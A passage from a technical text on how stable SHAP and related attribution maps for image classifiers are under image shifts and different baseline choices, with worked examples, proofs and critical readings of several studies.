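Czarnecki and colleagues tried a more modest use of interactions, to mark the ten most important regions of a photograph. Taking the ten highest Shapley values tends to pick several regions that share credit for the same thing. Their method, which comes from the problem of dividing items that cannot be split, such as seats in a parliament, first estimates a synergy for each pair of regions. It takes each group's surplus, the part that its smaller subgroups do not account for, and divides it evenly among all pairs of the group's members. It then picks regions one at a time, and after each pick it lowers the values of the regions that have high synergy with the chosen one.

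Their worked example is a picture of a brown bear, classified by EfficientNet-B0, a fairly small convolutional network. They divided the picture into 247 regions and replaced missing regions with an average of 50 random images. Seven of the ten regions with the highest Shapley values were on the bear's shoulders. The new method chose regions that were more spread out. Their Shapley values summed to 27% less than those of the top ten, and their synergies summed to 67% less.

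Synergy fell a lot partly because the method penalises it directly, so the trade-off may be less good than it looks. A separate measure of how tightly the chosen regions cluster also fell, from 0.75 to 0.58. Neither number shows that the selected regions are enough for the network to recognise a bear, or that people find them more useful.

The two-copy detector gives a reason to check. Suppose the method has to select two of the four bright pixels. All four are tied at first, so suppose it picks $a_1$. Then $a_2$ loses value because its synergy with $a_1$ is positive, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ gain value because their synergy with $a_1$ is negative. The second pick therefore comes from copy B. The selection now has one pixel from each copy, and the detector outputs 0 when only those two pixels are present. Selecting regions large enough to hold a whole copy would avoid this.

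Even at the level of regions, the method takes a lot of computation. Czarnecki and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the bear photograph. They report that collecting 1,000 samples took about an hour on a supercomputer with A100 graphics processors, so at that rate the one photograph would take about two days.

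## Shifting the image and checking that the explanation follows

We can work out the correct SHAP map by hand for a five-pixel detector, but not for a large trained network. We can still check one property of the large network's map without knowing the correct answer. If the network gives the same output wherever the object is, moving the image should move the map by the same amount and change nothing else.

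Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this check into a score. Let $G$ be a set of shifts, $T_g x$ the image $x$ after shift $g$, and $e(x)$ the attribution map of $x$. The equivariance score is

$$\text{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(e(T_g x),\; T_g e(x)\big)$$

Each term uses cosine similarity to compare the map of the shifted image with the shifted map of the original image. Cosine similarity multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both maps. It is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if the products add up to zero, and −1 if one map is a negative multiple of the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose a measure that ignores scale because they care about which pixels matter relative to others.

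A ring of three pixels shows how the score works. A pixel that leaves the right edge comes back at the left, and the network adds up the three brightness values, so no shift changes its output. If the baseline is the fixed image 0, 0, 0.5, each pixel's Shapley value is its brightness minus the baseline's brightness at the same position, because the network is a plain sum.

| Shift | Image | Its map | Original map, shifted | Cosine |
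|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, −0.5 | −0.5, 1, 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, −0.5, 1 | 0.89 |

The score is the mean of the last column, 0.90. With an all-black baseline, each map would be identical to its image and the score would be 1. So the map can fail to follow the image even when the network is a sum over pixels and the additive explanation is exact for every coalition.

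### A network that ignores position exactly

A fair test needs a network whose output does not depend on position, because otherwise a changed map might be correct. Crabbé and van der Schaar built one based on All-CNN, a design that relies almost entirely on convolution layers. Their version has three convolution layers with 16, 64 and 128 filters, which move one cell at a time and wrap around at the edges. Global average pooling then produces 128 averages, which three dense layers turn into class scores. The averages contain no position information, so the dense layers can't make the output depend on it.

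They trained this network on Fashion-MNIST and added ten black pixels to each side of the 28 × 28 images so that small shifts would not cut off any clothing. They then shifted each of 500 test images by every combination of 0 to 9 pixels horizontally and 0 to 9 vertically. These 100 shifts per image gave 50,000 comparisons for each attribution method.

Two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, did badly. Gradient SHAP is a fast approximation that uses the network's gradients and randomly drawn baselines, while feature permutation replaces a feature with values from other inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested networks for heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional shapes and film reviews, and they describe both methods as consistent failures. They show five pairs of Gradient SHAP maps for clothing, with cosine similarities of 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21. At 0.06,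 two maps of the same garment, for the same prediction, have almost nothing in common. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked these pairs to illustrate failure, so they are examples of how bad the results can get, not typical results.

The cause of the failure is unclear. The paper's main text attributes it to random baselines, which may not stay the same when the image is shifted. But the appendix lists an all-zero image as the baseline for every method that needs one, and shifting an all-zero image does not change it. The two accounts conflict unless Gradient SHAP was an unstated exception.

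Random sampling in the software may also cause the disagreement. Crabbé and van der Schaar used Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. According to its current documentation, Gradient SHAP picks a random baseline from a supplied set, then a random point between that baseline and the image, and repeats this only five times by default. If the user supplies no baseline, the software uses zero, but the points along the path are still random. Two runs on the same image can therefore give different maps. A simple control would be to run the method twice without shifting the image. If those two maps differ as much as maps made before and after a shift, the shift does not explain the disagreement.

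### Why exact Shapley values follow the image

With exact Shapley values, the failure would not have occurred on this network, as long as the baseline was a single colour. To prove this, let $T$ be a shift that moves every pixel by $t$ and wraps around at the edges. Let $m_b(x,S)$ be the image that keeps the pixels of $x$ in coalition $S$ and takes the rest from the baseline $b$, and let $S+t$ be the coalition after the shift. The proof assumes that the network is invariant, $f(Tz) = f(z)$ for every image $z$, and that the shift does not change the baseline, $Tb = b$.

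1. Masking an image and then shifting it gives the same result as shifting the image and then masking the shifted positions. A shift only moves pixels and never blends them, so $T\,m_b(x,S) = m_{Tb}(Tx,S+t)$. Because $Tb = b$, this equals $m_b(Tx,S+t)$.

2. Matching coalitions therefore have equal values:
$$v_{Tx}(S+t) = f\big(m_b(Tx,S+t)\big) = f\big(T\,m_b(x,S)\big) = f\big(m_b(x,S)\big) = v_x(S)$$

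3. A marginal contribution is a difference between two such values. So pixel $p$ adds exactly as much to $S$ in the original image as pixel $p+t$ adds to $S+t$ in the shifted one.

4. Every order of the original pixels corresponds to exactly one order of the shifted pixels. The Shapley value gives all orders the same weight, so the averages are also equal:
$$\phi_{p+t}(Tx) = \phi_p(x)$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove similar results for Integrated Gradients and its relatives, and for methods that remove one pixel at a time from the full image. The proof above applies their argument about single pixels to every coalition. In both cases the transformation has to move pixels without mixing them. A 45° rotation mixes them because the rotated pixels don't land on the grid, so the only rotations they test are quarter turns, alongside reflections.

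None of the four steps assumes that the network is additive or that the additive explanation fits it. The proof does need all orders to be weighted equally. A rule that always adds pixels from left to right doesn't meet this condition, and its explanations can fail to shift with the image. For example, suppose a detector on a ring of three pixels outputs 1 if any two neighbours are bright. For the image 1, 1, 0, the rule gives all the credit to pixel 2, which completes the pair. Shifting the image by two cells produces 1, 0, 1 and moves pixel 2 to position 1, but the rule now credits position 3 because it adds that position last.

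Additivity does not cause this failure. On a ring of six pixels, the image 1 1 0 1 1 0 contains two copies of the pattern from the two-copy detector. The additive explanation is wrong by 1/2 on every pair of bright pixels, but the Shapley map follows every shift exactly. For the summing network, the additive explanation is perfect, but the map does not follow the image because the baseline has a bright spot. Equivariance and additive fit are therefore separate properties, and we can infer little about one from the other.

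### When random baselines are harmless

Crabbé and van der Schaar advise using a baseline that does not change under the shift. For all cyclic shifts of an image, that means one uniform colour. This is sufficient, but it is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose instead that the value function averages over baselines $B$ from some distribution, and that a shifted baseline $TB$ has the same distribution as $B$. Then

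$$v_{Tx}(S+t) = E\,f\big(m_B(Tx,S+t)\big) = E\,f\big(m_{TB}(Tx,S+t)\big) = E\,f\big(T\,m_B(x,S)\big) = v_x(S)$$

The second equality replaces $B$ with $TB$, which does not change the average. The rest of the proof is the same as before. Only the distribution of baselines has to be invariant, not each individual baseline.

For example, suppose the ring's baseline is equally likely to have its 0.5 in any of the three positions. The average map for the image 1, 0, 0 is then 5/6, −1/6, −1/6, and it shifts with the image. The condition also holds for noise whose pixels are drawn independently from one distribution, and for a training set that includes every cyclic shift of every picture. It fails for the unshifted Fashion-MNIST pictures, because the clothes are in the middle of the frame, and for ordinary photographs, which tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom.

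The result holds only for the full average. The example code in Captum's documentation supplies 20 random noise images as baselines. Their distribution is shift-invariant, but these 20 images are not, and neither are the few that the software draws from them. Drawing more images from the full distribution would bring the map closer to equivariance, while drawing more from the same 20 would only bring it closer to the map for those 20. Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, inherits equivariance. This is true if every baseline is invariant or, for the full average, if their distribution is.

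One can avoid the problem by shifting the drawn baselines along with the image. If the network is invariant, the exact maps then match for every draw, so any remaining mismatch comes from the rest of the estimator. This works only as a test, because someone who receives a single photograph has no original position to shift the baselines from.

Conditional baselines depend on the distribution of real images. If a patch of blue usually sits above grass in the training data, what plausibly surrounds that patch depends on where it is in the frame. The exact conditional SHAP map can therefore change with the patch's position even if the network is perfectly invariant to shifts.

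### Networks that are almost invariant

Most real classifiers do not satisfy the condition $f(Tz) = f(z)$. Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that widely used networks, including VGG16 and ResNet-50, can change their output drastically when an image moves by as little as one pixel. They trace this to layers that keep only some of the cells in a feature map, such as max pooling over small windows. These layers violate the sampling theorem, which gives how densely one has to sample a signal to keep its detail.

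Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted images teaches networks to ignore shifts only for images very similar to those in the training set. This is a problem for SHAP because almost every image that a SHAP estimator feeds to the network is partly masked and therefore unlike the training photographs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured what happens to attribution maps as the invariance weakens. They replaced the global pooling in their All-CNN with flattening, which passes every cell of the last feature maps to the dense layers as a separate input. They trained one such network on randomly shifted images and another on unshifted ones. The network trained on shifted images was almost invariant, but its attribution maps were much less equivariant than those of the original design. (For Fashion-MNIST, their list of layers also includes small-window max pooling. However, the flattened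 layer has 294,912 inputs, which is 128 × 48 × 48, so these networks apparently had no such pooling.)

They saw the same thing in larger networks built to be roughly invariant under rotations and reflections. The predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients lost their equivariance. On CINIC-10, a set of small colour photographs, the mean equivariance scores for quarter turns and reflections were 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients would score 1 on an exactly invariant network, so its shortfall of 0.13 arises because the network is not exactly invariant. Gradient SHAP scores only 0.06 lower, so most of its shortfall in this test is not specific to SHAP.

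An almost invariant network can have maps that move around so much partly because "almost invariant" is a weak claim here. Crabbé and van der Schaar compute the cosine similarity between the class probabilities before and after the transformation. If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity is still 0.995, although the second class has become ten times as likely.

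Single pixels also have tiny attributions. The earlier bound for two networks applies here too, so if the outputs for matching coalitions differ by up to 0.01, the Shapley values of matching pixels can differ by up to 0.02. A padded Fashion-MNIST image has 2,304 pixels, so an output of 1 divided among them averages about 0.0004 per pixel, and the allowed difference is 46 times as large. The actual change may be far smaller because differences on separate coalitions will often cancel out, but near-invariance does not guarantee this.

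Gradients have no such bound. A ripple 0.001 high barely changes the output, but it can add any slope if it is narrow enough. Exact Shapley values are computed from differences between outputs, so exact SHAP is probably less vulnerable than the collapse of the gradients suggests. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee point out that earlier work on robustness had concentrated on gradient-based methods. They derive limits on how much attributions based on removing features, including SHAP, can change when the input or the model changes slightly.

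### When a changed map is the right one

If the network's behaviour depends on position, a faithful map should depend on it too. In the earlier example of max pooling over pairs of cells followed by an average, we can treat the cells that hold 3 and 5 as the players, with a baseline of zero.

| Feature map | Output | Credit for the 3 | Credit for the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
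| 0, 3, 5, 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the two cells are in the same pooling window, so the 3 adds nothing once the 5 is present. After a shift by one cell, they are in separate windows and both contribute in full. Each row gives the exact Shapley values, and a method that gave the same credit in both rows would miss a real change in how the cells affect the network's output.

The example also shows a weakness of the equivariance score. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so it is 0.99 between the two rows even though the total credit rises by 60%.

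Suppose the Shapley values are exact and the baseline is uniform. Let $d(S) = v_{Tx}(S+t) - v_x(S)$ be the amount by which the shift changes the output for coalition $S$. By linearity, the difference between the two maps, once aligned, is the Shapley map of $d$. So the maps can differ only if shifting at least one masked image changes the network's output. By efficiency, the differences add up to $f(Tx) - f(x)$, the change in the prediction.

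If the prediction has not changed, the differences in attribution add up to zero, but some pixels can still gain what others lose. Checking that the predicted class, or even its exact score, stayed the same is therefore not enough. A better check is to run the network on matching masked images before and after the shift. If those outputs agree but the maps do not, the estimator caused the discrepancy. If the outputs disagree, at least some of the change in the map is faithful to the network.

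A faithful change in the SHAP map may still not be useful. The network may give the same output wherever a complete photograph is shifted, and be sensitive to position only when grey squares cover most of the picture. A SHAP map that changes for this reason is correct about the value function, but someone who wants to know which part of an X-ray mattered has good reason to find the change unhelpful.

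### Natural transformations and a trivial way to pass

Cyclic shifts with black borders simplify proofs, but real photographs change in less orderly ways. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, studied natural, often unintentional changes rather than the deliberate attacks that earlier work had used to manipulate explanations. They expected explanation maps to stay the same when colours changed, and to move with the object when it was translated, rotated or rescaled.

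The stability of the explanations varied a lot between methods and between transformations. Guided Backprop and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a signal backwards through the network using modified rules, were among the more stable methods. In general, explanations were less robust than classifications, whether or not Tětková and Hansen had trained the networks on transformed images. This fits the result for the flattened All-CNN, where training on shifted images fixed the predictions much better than the maps.

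A high equivariance score is necessary for a good explanation of an invariant network, but not sufficient. A method that gives every pixel the same attribution scores 1, and so does an edge detector that draws the outlines in the image without using the network.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) try to correct for this with COSE (consistency-sensitivity), a metric that rewards maps for staying consistent under simple image transformations but penalises them for not changing when they should. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients to produce a coarse heatmap, did best overall. However, its maps varied too little on datasets with closely related classes, such as bird species. Coarse heatmaps are easier to keep stable, partly because they contain less detail.

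None of the methods that stand out in these two studies is a Shapley method. The studies' results show that instability is common among attribution methods, but we can't tell from them how stable an exact SHAP map would be.

### Fixing the baseline or averaging over shifts

If the network is invariant, using a single colour as the baseline makes exact Shapley values equivariant without extra computation, although the choice of colour affects the map in other ways. A single-colour baseline does not correct estimation error or a network's dependence on position.

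A more general remedy is to compute a map for every shifted copy of the image, shift each map back, and take the average:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} T_g^{-1}\, e(T_g x)$$

If $G$ contains every cyclic shift, $\bar e$ is exactly equivariant for any deterministic method and any network, because shifting the image by $h$ only reorders the maps in the sum and shifts each one by $h$.

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a different average, which leaves out the step of shifting back:

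$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} e(T_g x)$$

Plain averaging over the shifted copies makes an explanation invariant, meaning it is the same for every copy. They use it for explanations that should not depend on position, such as whether a concept like "shoe" is present in the network's internal representation. It would make attribution maps useless by removing the position information. On the three-pixel ring with a black baseline, the maps of the three shifted images are 1, 0, 0, then 0, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 1. Their plain average is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, which no longer shows where the bright pixel is. Shifting each map back before averaging gives 1, 0, 0.

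With the uneven baseline (0, 0, 0.5), the shifted-back maps are (1, 0, −0.5), (1, −0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0). Their average is (5/6, −1/6, −1/6), the same map that came from placing the baseline's bright spot at random. The two maps match because, for an invariant network, shifting the image against a fixed baseline and then shifting the map back has the same effect as shifting the baseline the other way. Averaging over shifts therefore amounts to using a shift-invariant distribution of baselines.

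For a network that does depend on position, averaging has a less welcome consequence. With a uniform baseline, linearity makes $\bar e$ the exact Shapley map of a different classifier, one that averages the original network's outputs over all the shifts:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(T_g x)$$

In the pooling example, averaging over the two positions gives credits of 1.125 and 2.125, which add up to 3.25, halfway between the two real outputs. The averaged map looks tidier, but it doesn't explain either prediction. One solution is to use $\bar f$ as the classifier too, so that the map and the prediction come from the same model. Otherwise, the average hides position-dependence that an auditor may be looking for.

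Explaining many shifted copies of an image also takes a lot of computation. With 100 shifts and 50,000 Kernel SHAP samples per map, one image would require 5 million evaluations of the network. But averaging 100 independent estimates reduces random error by a factor of ten, so some of that computation would be worthwhile even without the shifts.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, use the same idea with small transformations only. They apply slight random shifts or rotations and some noise to the image, compute an attribution for each version, undo each transformation and average the results. They designed the method for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and often produce grid-like artefacts in attribution maps. DAVE starts from part of the network's gradient and is not a Shapley method. In one illustration, after an image is rotated by 5° and moved 20 pixels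 horizontally and 8 vertically, DAVE highlights much the same features as before, while two rival methods do not. Averaging over small transformations gives only approximate equivariance, because two small shifts in a row can fall outside the range of the average. But it takes much less computation than going through every position, and it avoids large shifts that might change what is in the picture.

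### Training the classifier to use the same evidence

Averaging changes only the explanation, whereas Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, fine-tune the classifier itself to rely on the same parts of the object before and after a transformation. Earlier methods pursued this aim by making gradient-based maps agree across the transformation. Jiao and colleagues object that such maps may not reflect what drives the prediction, so two maps can agree even when the prediction depends on different parts of the image.

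They use an attribution method called LIMA, which divides the image into regions and searches for a small set that supports the prediction. It starts with an all-zero image and adds one region at a time, choosing the one that most increases a score. The score is high if the network confidently predicts the right class from the chosen regions alone and loses that prediction when they are removed from the full image. The search stops when the network's output for the predicted class reaches 0.7. Unlike SHAP, LIMA produces an ordered list of regions rather than shares that add up to the output.

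For the transformed image, the network should choose the corresponding regions in the same order. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, r(x)\,(L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{stop}})$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new terms. The factor $r(x)$ is 1 only if the network classifies the original image correctly and confidently, and the chosen regions cover a small enough area. Otherwise it is 0, so that training does not reinforce bad evidence.

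At step $i$ of the search, let $q_i(a)$ be the score after adding region $a$ to the regions already chosen, and let $a_i^*$ be the region that should come next. $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the average, over all steps and all other candidates $a$, of

$$\max\big(0,\; q_i(a) - q_i(a_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

This penalises the network whenever another region scores higher than the right one or within a margin $\delta$ below it. $L_{\text{stop}}$ is $\max(0,\, 0.7 - p + \delta)$, where $p$ is the output for the predicted class once all the chosen regions are visible. Together, these terms make a search with discrete steps usable in ordinary gradient-based training. To save time, Jiao and colleagues use only 16 regions and apply the extra terms once every 20 iterations. With these settings, an epoch of training a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs, takes 5.4 hours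 on one A100 processor, compared with 2.6 hours without the extra terms.

Stability here is the overlap between the chosen regions before and after a flip, with a penalty for very large regions. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for the transformer ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger ViT-L/16. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in both cases. Two earlier methods that train for agreement between gradient-based maps did not improve stability and reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points.

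These stability figures are for transformers. For convolutional networks, Jiao and colleagues report accuracy on the full ImageNet:

| Network | Unchanged images | Cropped | Rotated | Affine warp | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.82 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. Cropping, which simulates translation, benefits least from the training, with a gain of 0.03 points for one network and a loss of 0.13 for the other. These results therefore provide little evidence that the method makes convolutional networks less sensitive to shifts in particular.

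The gain in stability for transformers also deserves some caution. A stability of 0.27 is still low, and the training optimises the same attribution method that the test uses. On the full ImageNet, the chosen regions shrank from 55% to 31% of the image for ViT-B/16, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the penalty for large regions. Maps from a gradient-based method not used in training showed mixed improvement in locating objects. The preprint also contains drafting notes, including a reminder to verify the name of a metric, so its figures may change.

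Using SHAP maps in such a loss would take a lot of computation, but the equivariance proof suggests a target that needs less. During training, one could mask an image at random, shift the masked image, and penalise any difference between the network's outputs before and after the shift. If the outputs were equal for all such pairs, the network's exact Shapley maps would shift with the image, provided the baseline was uniform. Each penalty would need two evaluations of the network and no attribution map.

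## Changing what counts as a missing pixel

If a network's output doesn't depend on position, the exact Shapley map shifts with the image under any single-colour baseline. But black, grey and white baselines can produce different maps of the same image. The Shapley axioms don't determine which colour to use, because they apply only after someone has chosen a value function.

### Ways to fill the hole

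Filling missing pixels with a fixed colour takes the least computation, with one run of the network per coalition. But the network then has to classify images with flat, hard-edged holes, and when the players are single pixels, many of these images look like static. An ordinary training set contains nothing like them. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black cat also get no credit, because replacing them with black doesn't change the image.

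Blurring replaces a missing pixel with an average of its surroundings. This creates fewer sharp borders, but it removes only fine detail. A blurred dog is still a brown blob on grass, which may be enough for the network to recognise it. Blurring a clear sky changes almost nothing, so the sky gets almost no credit even if the network relies on its colour.

Inpainting uses a second model to fill in the missing pixels with plausible content. The images look more natural, but the explanation depends on two models, and the inpainting model may put the dog's head back. That model also has little information to use when the coalition keeps only a few pixels.

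Filling in missing pixels with values from other images produces collages whose patches rarely fit their surroundings, and the network must run on every collage before its outputs can be averaged. For a small table of wine measurements, Lin and colleagues used 250 draws per coalition. For images, they used only fixed colours because the alternatives take a lot of computation and are less common.

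With the conditional distribution, every image the network sees is realistic, at least in theory. But nobody knows this distribution for photographs, so a generative model must be trained to approximate it, and Lin and colleagues warn that such estimates are complex and error-prone. Conditional removal can also credit pixels that the network never uses. Suppose a model outputs the value of pixel A, and pixel B always equals A in the data. Knowing B then reveals A, so each pixel gets half the credit.

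### A blank image with nonzero attributions

Unnatural images can produce attributions for things that are not in the picture. Take a detector that scans a row of three pixels and outputs the largest rise in brightness from one pixel to the next. The image is plain white (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is black (0, 0, 0). Neither contains an edge, so the output is 0 for both, but some of the partly masked images do contain edges:

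| Pixels kept | Masked image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| All | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Pixel 3 creates a rise whenever it joins before pixel 2, as it does in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is +1/2. Pixel 1 removes a rise whenever it joins after pixel 2, also in three orders, so its value is −1/2. Pixel 2 creates a rise in two orders and removes one in two others, so its value is 0. The values add up to zero, as efficiency requires, but the map for this blank image still has one red pixel and one blue pixel.

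Masking creates edges, which the detector then finds. The detector is working as designed, and there is no estimation error. A convolutional network applies its edge filters at every position, so it can detect the border of a masked region wherever that region is.

Other removal rules give different maps of the same white image:

| Missing pixels become | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
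| Black | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixels from an all-black or all-white image, with equal chance | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A blurred copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, if all real images have a single shade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a mid-grey image, even the signs depend on the baseline. Black gives −1/4, 0 and 1/4, while white gives 1/4, 0 and −1/4.

The rows of zeros seem right for an edge detector, but the baselines that produced them would fail for other detectors. If the network measured average brightness, a black baseline would give each white pixel 1/3, but a white baseline or a blurred copy would still give it zero.

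A map of zeros doesn't prove that masking did no harm, either. If the three pixels formed a ring, masking would create a false edge in six of the eight coalitions. Each of those partly masked images would contain a rise and have an output of 1. The three pixels would still get equal values by symmetry, and those values would be zero by efficiency.

### When zero stops meaning black

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, gave an early demonstration that the reference colour matters. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and only the constants in its first layer differ. If a first-layer unit computes $w^\top x + b$ and the shift is $m$, the new constant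 is $b - w^\top m$, and

$$w^\top(x+m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks therefore give the same output for every digit, and their gradients are also identical. But Integrated Gradients produced different maps when its reference was an image of zeros, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in each dataset as the reference, the maps matched.

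They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant and compensated for it in the same way. This time the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with the darkest value as the reference.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test SHAP, and the network they describe is a three-layer perceptron, although they call it convolutional. But the algebra also applies to exact Shapley values. If the baseline shifts by $m$ along with the image, each masked image also shifts by $m$, so the coalition values and pixel attributions stay the same. If the baseline stays at zero, a white pixel that had credit in the first encoding gets none in the second, where it equals the baseline.

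Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would likewise have left the Shapley values unchanged. Leaving it out amounts to comparing the original digit with a checkered reference, and a map that shows the checkers is correct for that comparison, though nobody intended to make it. So the experiment is better evidence against careless choices of baseline than against attribution methods that use baselines. The mistake is easy to make because software often subtracts the average colour from photographs before they reach the network, and a pixel value of zero then represents the average colour instead of black.

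### Watermarks that light up in every map

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier of horses and cars. The resulting attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can expose a network's shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

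They trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs in three settings:

- confounded, with a pale, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each;
- no watermark in training.

The networks in the confounded setting did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on images from that setting but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones.

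Clark and colleagues then explained each test image twice, with and without the watermark. They used Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. Only Gradient SHAP belongs to the SHAP family, and it is the gradient-based approximation that failed the shift test, here with a baseline of zeros. None of the five methods computes Shapley values by removing pixels. For each map, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution inside the watermark's outline by the average over the whole image. For Gradient SHAP the ratios were about:

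| Training setting | Test image with watermark | Same image without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermark | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The watermark stands out in all three rows, most of all for networks trained without it. Across the three settings, its presence in the test image explained 63% of the variance in the ratio for Gradient SHAP ($R^2 = 0.63$), and between 45% and 67% for the five methods. The training setting explained 10% for Gradient SHAP and between 8% and 31% for the five methods. When only the confounded and balanced settings were compared, the training setting explained just 2% or 3%. This comparison matters most to an auditor, because the watermark indicates the class in the confounded setting but not in the balanced one.

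A Laplace filter, which highlights edges without using a network, produced similar maps. The watermark explained 39% of the variance in the filter's ratio, and 51% when Clark and colleagues used the raw pixel values as the explanation.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same in two of the three settings, while Deconvolution and the other LRP version still highlighted the watermark. They conclude that Gradient SHAP is highly sensitive to raw pixel values.

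The baseline is a simpler explanation for this reversal. Gradient SHAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. A baseline of zeros is black in the original encoding, which is far from the color of a pale watermark, but white in the inverted encoding, which is close to it. Inverting the pixel values without also inverting the baseline therefore repeats the mistake from the MNIST experiment. A fairer test of sensitivity to the encoding would have used a black baseline in both encodings.

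Clark and colleagues go further and suggest that attributions are largely independent of the model, but their data do not quite support this. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so these networks did react to watermarks, and some of the importance in the third row may be real. The ratio also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the watermark as a whole has no effect, for example if one half raises the score for "dog" and the other half lowers it by the same amount. Comparing each network's output with and without the watermark would show how much it relied on it.

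In the confounded setting, a missing watermark is evidence for a cat. A black baseline also cannot measure this effect, because blacking out the top of a clean photograph never adds a watermark. Filling that region with pixels from other training images would measure it, because half of those images have the watermark.

The result is still a problem for someone who has only the maps. The watermark is bright in all of them, and its brightness hardly helps to tell a network that has learned the shortcut from one that has learned to ignore it.

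### What has to be smooth for a map to be stable

The removal rule also affects how far a map can move when the image or the network changes a little. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with $n$ pixels, the limit that Lin and colleagues derived for exact Shapley values is

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{n}\;K\;\|x-x'\|_2$$

where $K$ depends on the removal rule. For a fixed colour or values drawn from other images, $K = L$, the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. For conditional removal, $K = L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest size the output can have, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing pixels can change as the kept pixels change.

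The factor $2\sqrt{n}$ comes from applying the earlier bound for two networks to all $n$ attributions at once. For an MNIST image, it is 56.

Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee because a small change in the kept pixels can change which values are plausible for the removed ones. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the formula in Lin and colleagues reduces to $M = \tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. $M$ is about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5 at 0.99, and it grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often have correlations between 0.9 and 0.99.

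When the network changes instead of the image, the limit is $2\sqrt{n}$ times the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. Conditional removal has the advantage here because the difference is measured only on realistic images, while for the other rules it is measured on every possible input, including static and collages.

Lin and colleagues tested this on data with two identical features. One model used only the first feature and another used only the second, so their predictions always agreed. Conditional removal gave both models nearly the same attributions, while the other rules could give very different ones. Which result is better depends on the purpose, because someone studying the data may not care which feature a model uses, but it matters to someone checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature.

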